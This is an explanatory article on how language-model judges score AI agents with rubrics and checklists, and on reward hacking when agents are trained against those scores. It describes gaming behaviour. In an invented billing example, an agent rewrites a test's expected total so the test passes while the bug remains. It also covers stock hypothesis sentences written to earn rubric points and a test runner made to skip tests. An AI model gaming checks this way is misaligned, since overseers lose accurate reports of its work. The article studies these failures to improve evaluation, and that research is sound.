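# Rubrics and checklists for judging AI agents, and what happens when agents are trained against them

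## How a judge scores an agent's step with a rubric

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, clicking through web pages or sending messages. It reads the result of each action before taking the next. Developers often have a second language model, the judge, rate what the agent does, and they use the ratings to train the agent or to choose between actions it might take. A rubric is a written list of requirements that the judge uses to decide its rating. Much of the best evidence on rubrics comes from written answers, especially in medicine and science, and may not apply to agents, whose work runs over many steps and leaves files behind.

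### Steps, trajectories and late results

An agent step is one action, such as a tool call, an edit, a click or a reply, together with any reasoning the agent gives for it. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps and results in one attempt at a task. Researchers usually write it as a string of actions and observations, where an observation is whatever the environment returns, such as an error message or the contents of a file. They call the model being trained the policy because it can be seen as a rule for choosing what to write or do next, given everything so far.

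Rating each step with a language model can give training information that the final outcome leaves out. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward in software repair as 1 if the agent's final patch passes every test and 0 otherwise, after a trajectory of tens to hundreds of steps. Two attempts that both pass get the same 1, even if one went straight to the fault and the other kept rereading the same files. If every attempt fails, they all get 0, and training cannot favour the one that came close. The tests may also be flaky or incomplete, so a wrong patch sometimes gets a 1.

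Tasks with a single correct answer have the same problem. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that needs two searches, one to find which university employed a certain professor and another to find when that university opened. An agent that correctly guesses "1755" gets the same score as one that looks up both facts. Working out which steps deserve credit for a result is called credit assignment, and a single score at the end provides little information for doing it.

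Feedback that arrives after an attempt has ended cannot steer it, so *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) has a judge review a data science agent's partial trajectory at regular intervals. In one case, an agent had to sort voice clips into 12 commands, but a wrong file path made every test clip load as silence, and the agent labelled all 158,538 of them "unknown". Nothing in the trajectory showed an error, and the judge caught the mistake only because it could run its own checks on the agent's files. A judge that only reads the trajectory may take the agent's claims about its work at face value.

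Many tasks have no automatic test. For example, no program can check whether a research report is good.

The drawback of rating a step early is that the judge has to estimate how useful it will be before anyone knows. A step that looks like a detour may turn out to have found the cause of the problem. The score stands in for what the developer wants, and any later use of it, such as training, depends on how closely the two match.

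### How ratings become pressure

A rating that nobody acts on doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Optimization pressure begins when developers train on a score or select by it, because both favour any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the developers didn't intend.

The simplest form of selection is best-of-n, in which the policy produces n candidates, the judge scores each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates can be complete attempts or single steps. In Han and colleagues' system, the coding agent proposes several next actions, and the judge scores the trajectory so far with each action appended. In the setting that uses the least compute, the system runs only the highest-scoring action, which takes much less compute than completing n attempts. *EGSS* (2026), also on software agents, uses this procedure only at steps where the agent is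 uncertain what to do.

If a judge's scores contain errors, the top-scoring candidate is disproportionately likely to be one the judge scored too high. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain this bias by the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Adding candidates creates more chances for the judge to overrate one. The true quality of the top-scoring candidate can therefore rise for a while and then fall, even as the winning score keeps going up.

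Training applies the pressure to the policy itself. A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The policy makes several attempts at the same task and each attempt receives a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each one, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines as follows:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

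Suppose four attempts score 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The mean is 0.5, and the advantages are about 1.3, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. The update makes the choices in the first two attempts more likely and those in the last two less likely, with limits on how far the policy can move at once. Because only differences within the group affect the update, the policy can't learn from test rewards when all four attempts fail and get the same reward. A rubric score can still rank those attempts.

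Standard GRPO assigns one advantage to a whole attempt. A developer who wants to reward individual steps has to score each one. The developer can even train only on an overseer's approval of each step, ignoring the final result.

Reward hacking occurs when the trained score rises while the quality it stands for stagnates or falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The textbook also notes that reward hacking occurs under best-of-n selection as well as under training.

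### Three ways to get a score

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. Each requirement is called an item (or a "criterion" in many papers) and usually has a weight for its importance. If every item is a yes-or-no question, the rubric is a checklist.

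Rubrics can be general or specific to one task. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study of written answers, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft 7 to 20 items for each question, using a reference answer. The model also labelled each item, and the researchers turned the labels into weights: 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. For coding agents, Han and colleagues generate items that cover, for example, which files should be relevant to the issue, what kind of edit it needs, and whether the agent keeps repeating unproductive checks.

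Given a rubric, the most literal way to use it is the weighted sum. The judge decides on each item separately, and a formula does the rest:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of items, w is an item's weight, and c is 1 if the judge finds the item met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so scores from long and short rubrics are comparable. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also allow negative weights for things to avoid. An answer that avoids one of these things earns the absolute value of its weight, so "changes an unrelated file" at −1 scores the same as "changes no unrelated file" at +1.

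Developers can also show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one number, say from 1 to 10. This is called a rubric-guided overall score, or implicit aggregation. The rubric lists the items and how much each one matters, but the judge combines them without a fixed formula.

In rubric-free judging, the judge receives the task and the output but no list of criteria. It either gives an overall score or compares two outputs and picks the better one.

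The literature confusingly uses "holistic" for overall judgments made with a rubric and for those made without one. Chen and colleagues criticise holistic scoring as an opaque single number with no stated criteria, but a few lines later report a finding that "holistic" judges with detailed rubrics beat item-by-item judges on tasks that demand completeness. The training experiments of Gunjal and colleagues on written answers invite the same confusion, because the overall score that did best there was guided by a rubric and so does not support judging without one. I think it is fair to read their result as a win over both rubric-free scoring and the weighted sum of item scores.

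### A failing test, rated on five items

In an invented example, a coding agent is working on a shop's billing software, and a test called test_invoice_total fails because the total is one cent too high. The cause could plausibly be a rounding error in the tax function or a wrong price in the test data. A judge rates the agent's next step. The judge can see the output of any command, but not whether the agent eventually fixes the bug.

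In Step A, the agent writes that test_invoice_total is failing, probably because of a rounding error, then prints the billing log. The log contains the wrong total, as it would under either cause. In Step B, the agent writes nothing and runs one command that prints the stored price, which is enough to tell which cause is real.

| Item | Weight | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the failing test | 2 | 2 | 0 |
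| States a hypothesis | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs a command relevant to the failure | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Changes no unrelated file | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Obtains evidence that separates the hypothesis from its rival | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 6 |

Step A scores higher than Step B, 7/10 to 6/10, although Step B did more to find the bug. Step A brought the agent no closer to a fix. A human supervisor might still prefer to read Step A, and there is some value in agents explaining themselves.

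Best-of-n would choose Step A. GRPO would train the agent toward steps like Step A more strongly than the one-point margin suggests, because it divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts differed only in this step, received rewards of 0.7 and 0.6, and made up the whole group, the mean would be 0.65 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the advantages would be +1 and −1.

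Part of Step A's score comes from literal satisfaction, which means meeting an item's wording without serving its purpose. The item "states a hypothesis" is meant to make the agent think about this particular failure and look in the right place. Step A's hypothesis, "Probably a rounding error", would fit many billing bugs, and the step does nothing to check it. The judge is still right to award the points because the sentence is a hypothesis, and a policy under training could learn to open every step with a similar sentence.

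Judge error is a different problem, in which the judge marks an item as met when it is not, or the reverse. A careless judge might see that the log concerns the invoice and give Step A the last three points, raising its score to 10/10. Mahmoud and colleagues found this sort of mistake in the grading of written answers, where judges accepted text on the right topic in place of the specific claim an item required, or gave credit when only half of a two-part requirement was met. A pedantic judge could make the opposite error and refuse Step B its three points, reasoning that a step that states no hypothesis cannot distinguish one hypothesis from another. Step B would then drop to 3/10. Some rubrics for agents let the judge abstain when the trajectory contains too little evidence to decide, as *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) proposes.

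In another example, Step C, the agent names the test, claims that the expected total is out of date, changes it to match the faulty output and reruns the test, which passes. The test file is related to the task, so Step C scores 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7 points, the same as Step A, even though the bug is still there. The judge marked each item correctly, but the rubric has no item against rewriting a test to make it pass. This is a rubric gap, meaning that the rubric leaves out something that matters. A better judge applying the same five items would give the same score.

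Step B loses because of how the items are weighted. The rubric contains the decisive item and the judge marks it correctly, but two sentences that are easy to write earn four points, while the decisive evidence earns three. With a weight of 5 on the last item, Step B would win by 8/12 to 7/12. A designer could also group the items so that easy points cannot make up for a missed essential. Either fix is obvious when the two steps are compared, but much less obvious when a language model is drafting thousands of rubrics in advance.

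This example doesn't show whether an overall judgment would do better. A judge that uses the rubric to give one overall score could notice that Step A's log leaves both causes open and rank Step B higher, but it might not. A judge without a rubric might prefer Step B because it is useful, or Step A because it reads like the work of a careful engineer.

Experiments can partly distinguish judge errors from flaws in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues use a reference panel of stronger judges that take no part in training and re-grade the same outputs afterwards. If the panel applies the same rubric and rejects items that the training judge accepted, that points to judge error. If strong judges prefer the trained model's answers when using the rubric but prefer the answers from before training when not using it, the rubric is more likely at fault. The panel can also be wrong, so this check is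 stronger but not conclusive.

Does a rubric make a judge more accurate on work that nobody has optimized against it, and how much of that accuracy remains after an agent has been trained on the score?

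## The case for rubrics: narrow questions leave a judge less room for error

A judge that rates an agent's step from 1 to 10 has to decide what a good step would look like, check the step against that standard, weigh its faults against its merits and turn the result into a number. It can make a mistake at any of these points, and nobody can tell from a "6" where the mistake was. Supporters of rubrics want to give most of this work to the rubric's writer, who decides in advance what matters and how much. The judge then only has to answer questions such as "Does the output of this command separate the two possible causes?"

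The argument for splitting a judgment into narrow questions rests on four claims. Judges should vary less when they answer narrow questions than when they give broad scores. Length and polish should sway them less, because a question about one fact gives them little reason to reward either. Weak judges should gain the most, because they have the most trouble working out on their own what a good answer needs. And people can read and correct a rubric, which they can't do with a standard that exists only inside the judge. Some of these claims have better evidence than others. Developers have built checklists for web agents, but the main training experiments in favour of rubrics used written answers.

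### Steadier scores

The largest improvement in consistency comes from *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents unsolved biomedical research questions. When several judge models scored the agents' answers on a few abstract dimensions, their rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.35, where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. The correlation rose to 0.82 when the judges used a fixed checklist for each question. The judges saw the agents' tool calls as well as their answers, so this test is closer to agent work than most of the evidence. However, the benchmark's developers had not yet compared the judges with human experts, and judges can agree with each other and still be wrong.

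Some of the benefit of splitting a score is plain statistics. Suppose a rubric has k equally weighted items and the judge gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The judge's mistakes then scatter the total score with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / k)

With p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.30 for a single item and about 0.09 for ten, assuming errors on different items are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten items only reduce it to about 0.18. Adding items also doesn't correct a judge that is too generous on every item.

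It is less clear that the answers need to be yes or no. The *OpenBioRQ* judges could also give half credit. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that language models agreed best with human raters on a 0–5 scale, and it cites older work in which human raters were more consistent on fine scales than on binary ones. But the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to define five levels for certain criteria when evaluating the Salamandra language models. The distinctions were too fine even for experts, so the team switched those criteria to binary. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), which had experts rate answers to clinical questions, the "partially agree" option added variability without any benefit.

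These results conflict less if the specificity of the question matters most. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) is consistent with this. More detailed instructions tended to keep a judge's scores stable when the prompt's wording changed, while going from a 5-point to a 7-point scale brought no consistent gain. "Does the answer recommend urgent imaging?" is easier to judge than "How thorough is the answer?", whatever scale the judge uses.

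### Training on rubrics in medicine and science

A steadier score is only useful for training if it produces a better model. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write answers that GPT-4o-mini judged. They collected about 20,000 questions in medicine and 20,000 in science. A language model wrote rubrics from the reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items each, close to the minimum of seven.

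One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The two rubric items with the most weight require the correct formula and a recommendation of about 150 mEq. Items with less weight cover why to correct only part of the deficit and whether the answer uses the patient's own measurements.

The most informative comparison used HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which clinicians wrote grading criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others, changing only what the judge worked from:

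| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain 1–10 score | 23.9% |
| 1–10 score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The 12-point gap between the plain score and the best rubric overstates how much decomposition helped, because the rubric also included information from the reference answer. When the judge could see that answer, the rubric's lead shrank to about 4 points. In the first version of the paper, which trained on the larger medical set, the lead was only 0.3 points (31.9% against 31.6%).

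The rubrics written without a reference answer are better evidence for decomposition. If a stronger model had written them, they could still have contained knowledge the judge lacked, but Gunjal and colleagues also varied the writer. When GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge, wrote the rubrics, the policy reached 32.7%. Even with rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached 31.9%. Neither writer could have given the judge much new knowledge, so working out the requirements before grading seems to have added around 8 points.

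The requirements have to be specific. Gunjal and colleagues also tried one generic rubric for every question, which checked whether the answer was correct, complete and concise, and whether it met the user's practical needs. In the first version of the paper, this rubric scored 24.7% on HealthBench, no better than the plain score's 24.9%. This makes sense because a judge deciding whether an answer "contains correct information without factual errors" has almost the same problem as a judge with no rubric.

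The best variant was the rubric-guided overall score, which is more awkward for the argument because the judge never answers the narrow questions one by one. In the first version's medical runs, the weighted sum scored 29.8% against the overall score's 31.9% with rubrics from GPT-4o, and 25.6% against 31.1% with rubrics from another OpenAI model, o3-mini. The 25.6% barely beat the plain score. Removing the importance labels from the items didn't hurt, and in a separate comparison the score was slightly higher without them, at 38.8% against 37.2%. These results are good evidence for showing a judge specific requirements, but rather weak evidence for making it rule on each one and adding up its answers.

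HealthBench is also an imperfect test because it too grades answers with rubrics. A policy trained on rubrics may have learned only to write answers that rubrics reward, for instance by mentioning every point that an item might ask about. Mentioning more points doesn't help on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and the conference version by Gunjal and colleagues still reports a relative gain of 7% over the plain score there.

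That reply rules out the worst suspicion, that the training taught only how to score well on a rubric, but the gain is small. Training with the plain score led to about 34% accuracy in the first version of the paper, so a 7% relative gain is 2.4 percentage points, or roughly five questions out of 198. The first version had reported a 13% gain from four runs, and the figure fell when the researchers averaged over ten.

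The comparison also favored rubrics, because the judge with a rubric had the reference answer's conclusions, while the judge giving a plain score had to work out the science itself. When a judge scored responses against the reference answer, the policy reached 37.8%, compared with 38.6% for the best rubric variant, and the spread between runs was several times larger than that difference. Both weighted-sum variants finished below the plain score. A multiple-choice test also can't show whether the policy's long answers improved, which is what most people want rubrics for.

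### How much weak judges gain

Gunjal and colleagues tested the claim about weak judges directly. They took expert-approved answers from HealthBench and had OpenAI's o3 make a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning, replacing specific advice with generalities or adding an outdated fact. Manual screening left 3,027 pairs. Judges with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and o3-mini, rated every answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted how often the original got the higher score.

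Rubrics helped judges of every size, and the smallest judges gained the most. The test somewhat favors rubrics, because the model that wrote them worked from a good answer, and each bad answer was a good one with something missing or spoiled. The rubric may therefore list the detail that o3 removed. Rubrics written without a reference answer are a fairer test, and they still beat the plain score, but by a smaller margin.

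The pattern was less consistent when the same study used judges of different sizes for training. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, rubrics raised the policy's HealthBench score from 22.0% to 26.7%, the largest gain. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the score barely changed (24.9% to 25.0%), while it rose 0.8 points with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. Weaker judges therefore did not reliably benefit more from rubrics. The figures do support the narrower claim that a rubric can make a judge useful when it would be too weak without one, which matters to anyone who has to grade millions of attempts on a small budget.

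### Checklists written from failed answers

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares a judge with a checklist to the same judge without one. It uses ordinary user requests and, again, written answers.

The researchers base their checklists on the ways an answer could fail. Four small models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, first answer a request with varying success. A 72-billion-parameter model then reads the attempts, lists the ways an answer could fail, turns each into a yes-or-no question and rates its importance from 0 to 100. The researchers did this for 130,000 requests. Checklists that a model writes from the request alone tend to repeat the request, and training on them produced a worse policy on two of the three benchmarks where the researchers compared the methods.

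The judge scores each yes-or-no item from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no, and the system averages 25 such scores per item to reduce noise. If a short program can check the item exactly, as with "Does the text contain three commas?", the system averages the program's result with the judge's score. The score for the whole answer is a weighted average of the item scores. Grading the full set took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors.

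The researchers then sampled two answers to each request from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. They mainly compared this method with scoring by the same 72-billion-parameter judge, using a nearly identical prompt without the checklist, and with scoring by two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which are networks trained on many preference judgments to give any answer a single score.

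| Feedback used in training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

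IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model follows explicit instructions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often its answers to general requests beat those of a GPT-4 model. Only training with the checklist improved on the starting model on every benchmark. Training with the same judge but no checklist made the model worse on all of them. This is among the clearest evidence in the literature for splitting a judgment into narrow questions.

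The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the checklist, because the checklist system also used checking programs. On FollowBench, the judge with a checklist but no programs scored 73.8, still well ahead of the judge without a checklist. But the programs with no judge scored 73.6, so a good part of the benefit may come from the checklist separating out requirements that ordinary code can check.

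The paper's results are weaker than its title suggests. Skywork matched the checklist on Arena-Hard and easily beat it on AlpacaEval. Checklists won on tests that consist of explicit requirements, which is the same problem as with HealthBench, although IFEval at least uses programs to check the requirements. The gains also depended on the starting model. Checklist feedback barely changed the Arena-Hard score of Qwen2.5-7B when training started from the version without instruction training.

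Checklists probably reduce a judge's bias toward length and style, but they don't remove it. AlpacaEval also reports win rates corrected for length, and the correction cuts Skywork's lead over the checklist from 8.6 points to 4.4. Training with Skywork evidently taught the model, in part, to write more. But the checklist's gain over the starting model also shrinks, from 2.7 points to 0.9. On Arena-Hard, correcting for style raises the checklist's gain from 3.3 points to 5.6.

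In one case, a judge without a checklist gave a score of 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and a jumble of several languages. When its checklist included the question "Is the text an accurate and complete translation of the English sentence?", the same judge gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0. A program checked the other item, whether the text was in Spanish, and passed both answers. The judge caught the jumble that the program missed, so using both can let each make up for the other's mistakes.

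Even this fairly gentle training produced some reward hacking. In early experiments, the models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues responded by adding one item to every checklist and giving it the maximum weight. The item requires the response to address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

### A reward that people can read

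That repair illustrates the last claim, that people can correct a rubric. The researchers saw a bad habit, added a sentence against it to the rubric and trained again. Someone who finds the same habit in a policy trained with a reward model has to collect new preference data and hope that the retrained reward model penalizes it.

Reading a rubric can also expose mistakes before training starts. One science question in Gunjal and colleagues' data asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, presumably a garbled "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric copied the word into an item labelled important, so a policy earns points for explaining what immulcifiers do. Any chemist who read that item would easily spot the error. A plain 1–10 score would not show whether the judge had rewarded the same mistake.

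Somebody still has to read the rubric items, though. The medical and science sets together contain about 305,000, and at ten seconds each, one person would need more than 800 hours. In practice, people can read a sample and then search the items for whatever goes wrong in training. That is more than they can do with a bare number, but it falls well short of somebody approving the whole reward.

### Telling excellent answers from great ones

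As a policy improves, the judge has to compare good answers with other good answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that mistakes in judging these good answers cause most over-optimization, their term for reward hacking.

Their argument starts from the usual goal of this kind of training, which is to raise the score without moving too far from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(u/β), where u is the answer's score and β sets how firmly training holds the policy to its starting point. Rank all the answers that the starting model might give by true quality, from 0 to 1, and suppose that a faulty score shuffles this ranking. The average true quality after training is then

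quality = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true quality of the answer with score u. The exponential gives high-scoring answers nearly all the weight. Take β = 0.1. A perfect score gives an average quality of 0.90. If the score puts the worse half of the answers in exactly the reverse order, quality still rounds to 0.90. If it reverses the better half, quality drops to 0.60. The calculation assumes that training reaches its ideal solution, which real training doesn't, but the intuition doesn't depend on that. A policy soon stops writing bad answers, and after that it hardly matters how well the judge can recognise them.

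Developers need examples of both great and excellent answers to teach a judge the difference, and a small model writes few of either. They can use answers from stronger models, but a reward model trained on these may learn to favor the stronger models' mannerisms. In medicine, Zhang and colleagues found that adding such answers to a reward model's training data raised the policy's win rate from 26.8% to 30.7% but left its HealthBench score at 30%. They suspect that the reward model had picked up superficial features that a judge prefers. They used only about 5,000 pairs with answers from stronger models, and other teams have had success using millions.

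A rubric captures only what its writer puts into words. In one method for improving rubrics, GPT-4.1 receives two strong answers and the current rubric, then revises the rubric to separate the answers better. In one case, both answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added an item on urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer recommended, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. It also gave three points for identifying the clot and another three for "avoids incorrect primary diagnosis", although the instructions forbade overlapping items.

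The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions with rubrics at different stages of revision:

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Revised with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Revised with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Revised with four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Same, with answers from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

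First-draft rubrics did worse than an ordinary reward model on win rate and about as well on HealthBench. Most rubrics are written by a language model in one go, so they may offer no advantage over a reward model in this setting. Revising the rubrics with one pair of great answers only raised the win rate to the reward model's 26.8%. Rubrics were clearly ahead on both measures only after revision with four pairs.

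The revisions helped most among strong answers, as the theory predicts. After revisions based on four pairs of great answers, the share of pairs that the rubric ranked correctly rose from 40.3% to 49.2% among strong answers, but only from 66.2% to 68.9% among weak ones. The researchers counted ties as errors, and rubrics tie often, so a figure below 50% does not necessarily mean that a rubric did worse than chance. Even so, the revised rubrics failed to pick the winner in about half of the comparisons between strong answers, which matter most.

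In longer training runs, policies trained on first-draft rubrics, or on rubrics revised with only one pair, peaked early and declined quickly in both win rate and benchmark score. Policies trained on the best rubrics also declined, but much later. Mahmoud and colleagues also found reward hacking in their own rubric training on written answers.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, decided which answer in a pair was truly better and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used one model for all three so that disagreements between models wouldn't affect the comparison between rubrics, but the accuracy figures and win rates therefore measure agreement with GPT-4.1. The HealthBench gains are more independent, since clinicians wrote those criteria. The researchers also chose prompts for which one answer is objectively better and left out creative and open-ended requests, which would be harder to judge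 with a rubric.

They then sorted the revisions by type. About 12% shifted an item's focus from superficial to substantive qualities, and 2% asked for better verification or evidence. The most common type, at 17%, required the answer to state or justify something explicitly. "States a hypothesis" in the billing example is an item of that type, and an agent can satisfy it by writing "Probably a rounding error".

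## The case against: a rubric becomes a target and is met to the letter

A written requirement is a stand-in for what its writer wants. In the billing example, the writer wants the agent to think about the failure, and the rubric asks for a sentence stating a hypothesis. If an agent has never trained on the rubric, the sentence is a decent sign of that thought, because the agent learned from the writing of people who had usually considered a hypothesis before stating it. Training on the rubric rewards the sentence with or without the thought, so sceptics expect the sentence to become a less reliable sign as training goes on.

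Researchers now treat this as a known hazard, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls rubric exploitation. *RubricArmor* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of policies, those that satisfy the letter of a rubric while overall quality falls and those that exploit the judge's biases. The theory behind the worry predates rubric training and comes partly from the economics of wages.

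### When a proxy can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a true reward, which measures what people want, with a proxy, which is the reward that training uses. The two are hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

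where J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and lowers the quality.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which work like rubric items. If each clean room is worth 1 to the owner but the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have the other two. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, it can't reverse the owner's preferences in this way. Bad weights can also cause a reversal. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 but the proxy counts each as 1, the robot scores 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 to the owner, and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen, which is worth 3.

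The rule of thumb from these cases is that omissions are safe as long as everything left out matters less in total than any single thing included. This standard is hard for a rubric to meet because many rubrics contain minor items, and the omissions combined would have to matter less than the most trivial of them.

Even the safe cases depend on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. A language model samples its words, so it can do something half the time. Suppose the robot cleans the attic every second round and does nothing else. Under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, this scores 0.5 on average, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0. The owner gets 0.5 from the first habit and 1 from the second, so the proxy again ranks the worse habit higher.

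Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of possible policies includes all the small variations on some policy, a proxy that is not hackable must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on average reward being a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. When two linear functions rank policies differently, some small change always increases one and decreases the other. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't rule out hacking, because the same argument applies to them.

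The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions and a reward that depends only on the current ones. With a finite list of policies, by contrast, a useful proxy that isn't hackable always exists. The definition of hackability is also very strict, because it counts reversals of any size, including those involving excellent policies with low scores that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

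### Work that nobody scores

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with limited resources, where the reward covers only some of the attributes a person cares about. They derive the exact conditions under which optimizing this incomplete reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

According to Skalse and colleagues, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result needs two assumptions. Each further gain in an attribute must be worth less than the one before (decreasing marginal utility) and must require giving up more of the other attributes (increasing opportunity cost). An agent that keeps increasing the listed attributes then gives up more and more of the unlisted ones for smaller and smaller gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that outcomes can improve if the reward can refer to every attribute, or if people can update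 it over time.

Economists had already studied the same problem in employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) seeks to explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. A bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the rest. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer does best to pay no bonus. This conclusion assumes that the tasks compete for the worker's attention and that the worker would do a reasonable amount of each without a bonus.

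*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this reasoning to AI. Designing a reward function is much like drafting a contract, because in both cases people have to turn their goals into terms they can implement.

Suppose the agent from the billing example can run ten commands per bug. It spends some on work the rubric lists, such as reproducing the failure, and the rest on work the rubric leaves out, such as checking that the fix hasn't broken other invoices. Each kind of work is worth the square root of the number of commands spent on it, so the first command helps most. The rubric score counts only the listed work, while true quality counts both kinds.

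| Commands on listed work | Commands on unlisted work | Rubric score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The score rises in every row. Quality improves at first, because the agent had been neglecting the listed work, and then falls below its starting level. The last step is the worst, adding 0.16 to the score while lowering quality by 0.84.

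In the same example, an employer might prefer a fixed wage. A worker who splits ten hours evenly without a bonus produces 4.47. If a bonus makes the worker spend every hour on the measured task, the worker needs 20 hours to produce as much.

All the damage in this example comes from the ten-command limit. An agent with unlimited commands could satisfy the rubric and still check the other invoices, and training would not discourage those checks. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for qualities that inevitably conflict. For example, an answer that covers more points is usually less concise, and a more thorough plan is usually harder to carry out.

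### Faults that nobody listed

The obvious remedy is to add the missing work to the rubric, which is feasible for things that an output should contain. A doctor can list what a good answer about severe acidosis has to mention, but nobody can list every false statement an answer might include or every way it might bury the important advice under trivia.

A rubric item that forbids changing the expected total would stop the billing agent from passing the test by rewriting it. The agent could still write code that returns the right total only for that one invoice, hide the error, or make the test runner skip the test. Whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate each of these tricks and add a separate item for it.

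The usual ways of writing rubrics make the imbalance worse. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write their rubrics and gave it a "pitfall" category for faults, but their prompt described the category as "Common mistakes or omissions; highlight things often missed". Something often missed is another thing the answer should contain. Items of that kind carried most of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined.

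Safety items can have the same weakness. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* gives the example of requiring a medical answer to tell the user to consult a healthcare provider. A policy can satisfy this item by ending every answer with the same disclaimer, regardless of how urgently the patient needs a doctor, or whether they need one at all.

The asymmetry isn't absolute, because a rubric can include a catch-all such as "no overlooked flaws", which a good judge might use to penalize a fault that nobody anticipated. But an item that broad gives the judge little more guidance than no rubric would.

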